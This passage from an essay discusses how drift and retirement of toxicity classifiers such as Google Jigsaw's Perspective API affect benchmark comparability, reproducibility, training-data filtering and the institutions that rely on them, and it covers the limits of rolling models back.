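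Even a better scoring model caused problems for research, because people compared new scores with old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same output.

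Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks that use an API to score models keep a control set and send it to the API whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models.

That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Once it closes, nobody outside the company will be able to check those results by running the texts again.

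### What it takes to restore an old category

How much of a learned category people can recover depends on what they have kept.

| What survives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Old scores only | Comparing a new model with the old one on the same items, but not on others |
| The definition and labelled examples | Training an approximate replacement |
| Weights, threshold, prompt and software settings | Running the old system on any item, or putting it back into service |

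Researchers outside Jigsaw will have mainly old scores from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and the annotation guidelines. They also warn that the problem could recur. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, uses a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model behind it can change. Operators who write their own definitions should also keep every version of the prompt, since restoring the weights would not restore a category that depended on a lost prompt.

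Better practices already exist. EleutherAI's evaluation software, which many researchers use to test language models, gives each test a version number. Contributors raise the number when they make a change that affects results, and record the date and reason.

Restoring an old model also restores its mistakes. A company that returned to the Perspective model of 2020 would again get high toxicity scores for arthropods. If only one part of a category has drifted, correcting that part may be better than restoring the old version.

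### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of a model can take minutes, but it does not reverse the changes in people and systems that adapted to the later version, including other models. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models. Because Perspective wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by and about LGBTQ+ people, this filtering removed too much of both. Correcting Perspective afterwards would not change models already trained on the filtered text. Their developers would have to restore the missing text and train them again.

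Institutions adapt as well. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one person writes that their community has basically no toxicity tool other than Perspective. Others recommend general language models, which each community can instruct differently. Once forums have written their own definitions of toxicity and trained moderators to use them, they might not go back to a shared standard even if Perspective reopened.

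People's expectations may even cause a restored model's category to widen again. Suppose that a school's filter flags every insult as bullying for two years before someone notices the error and restores the old version. By then, pupils have learned to report single insults, and teachers have punished those insults. The restored filter now seems to miss obvious cases, so complaints rise. If the school adjusts the threshold in response, the category will widen again, this time because people have learned the wider concept from the filter. Because of this looping effect, the school would have to explain the narrower definition to staff and pupils as well as restore the model.

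A society has no saved copy of its earlier concepts to restore. Its institutions can revise a written definition, as the American Psychiatric Association did in 1973 when it stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, but that decision did not end prejudice against gay people. Gibbons observes that attempts to narrow a concept face similar problems to attempts to widen it. People who now regard exclusion at work as bullying may think that someone who wants the older meaning back is excusing the exclusion. They may also have good reasons for the wider concept, and anyone who wants to reverse it has to answer them. Correcting a filter that has merely drifted requires no such answer.
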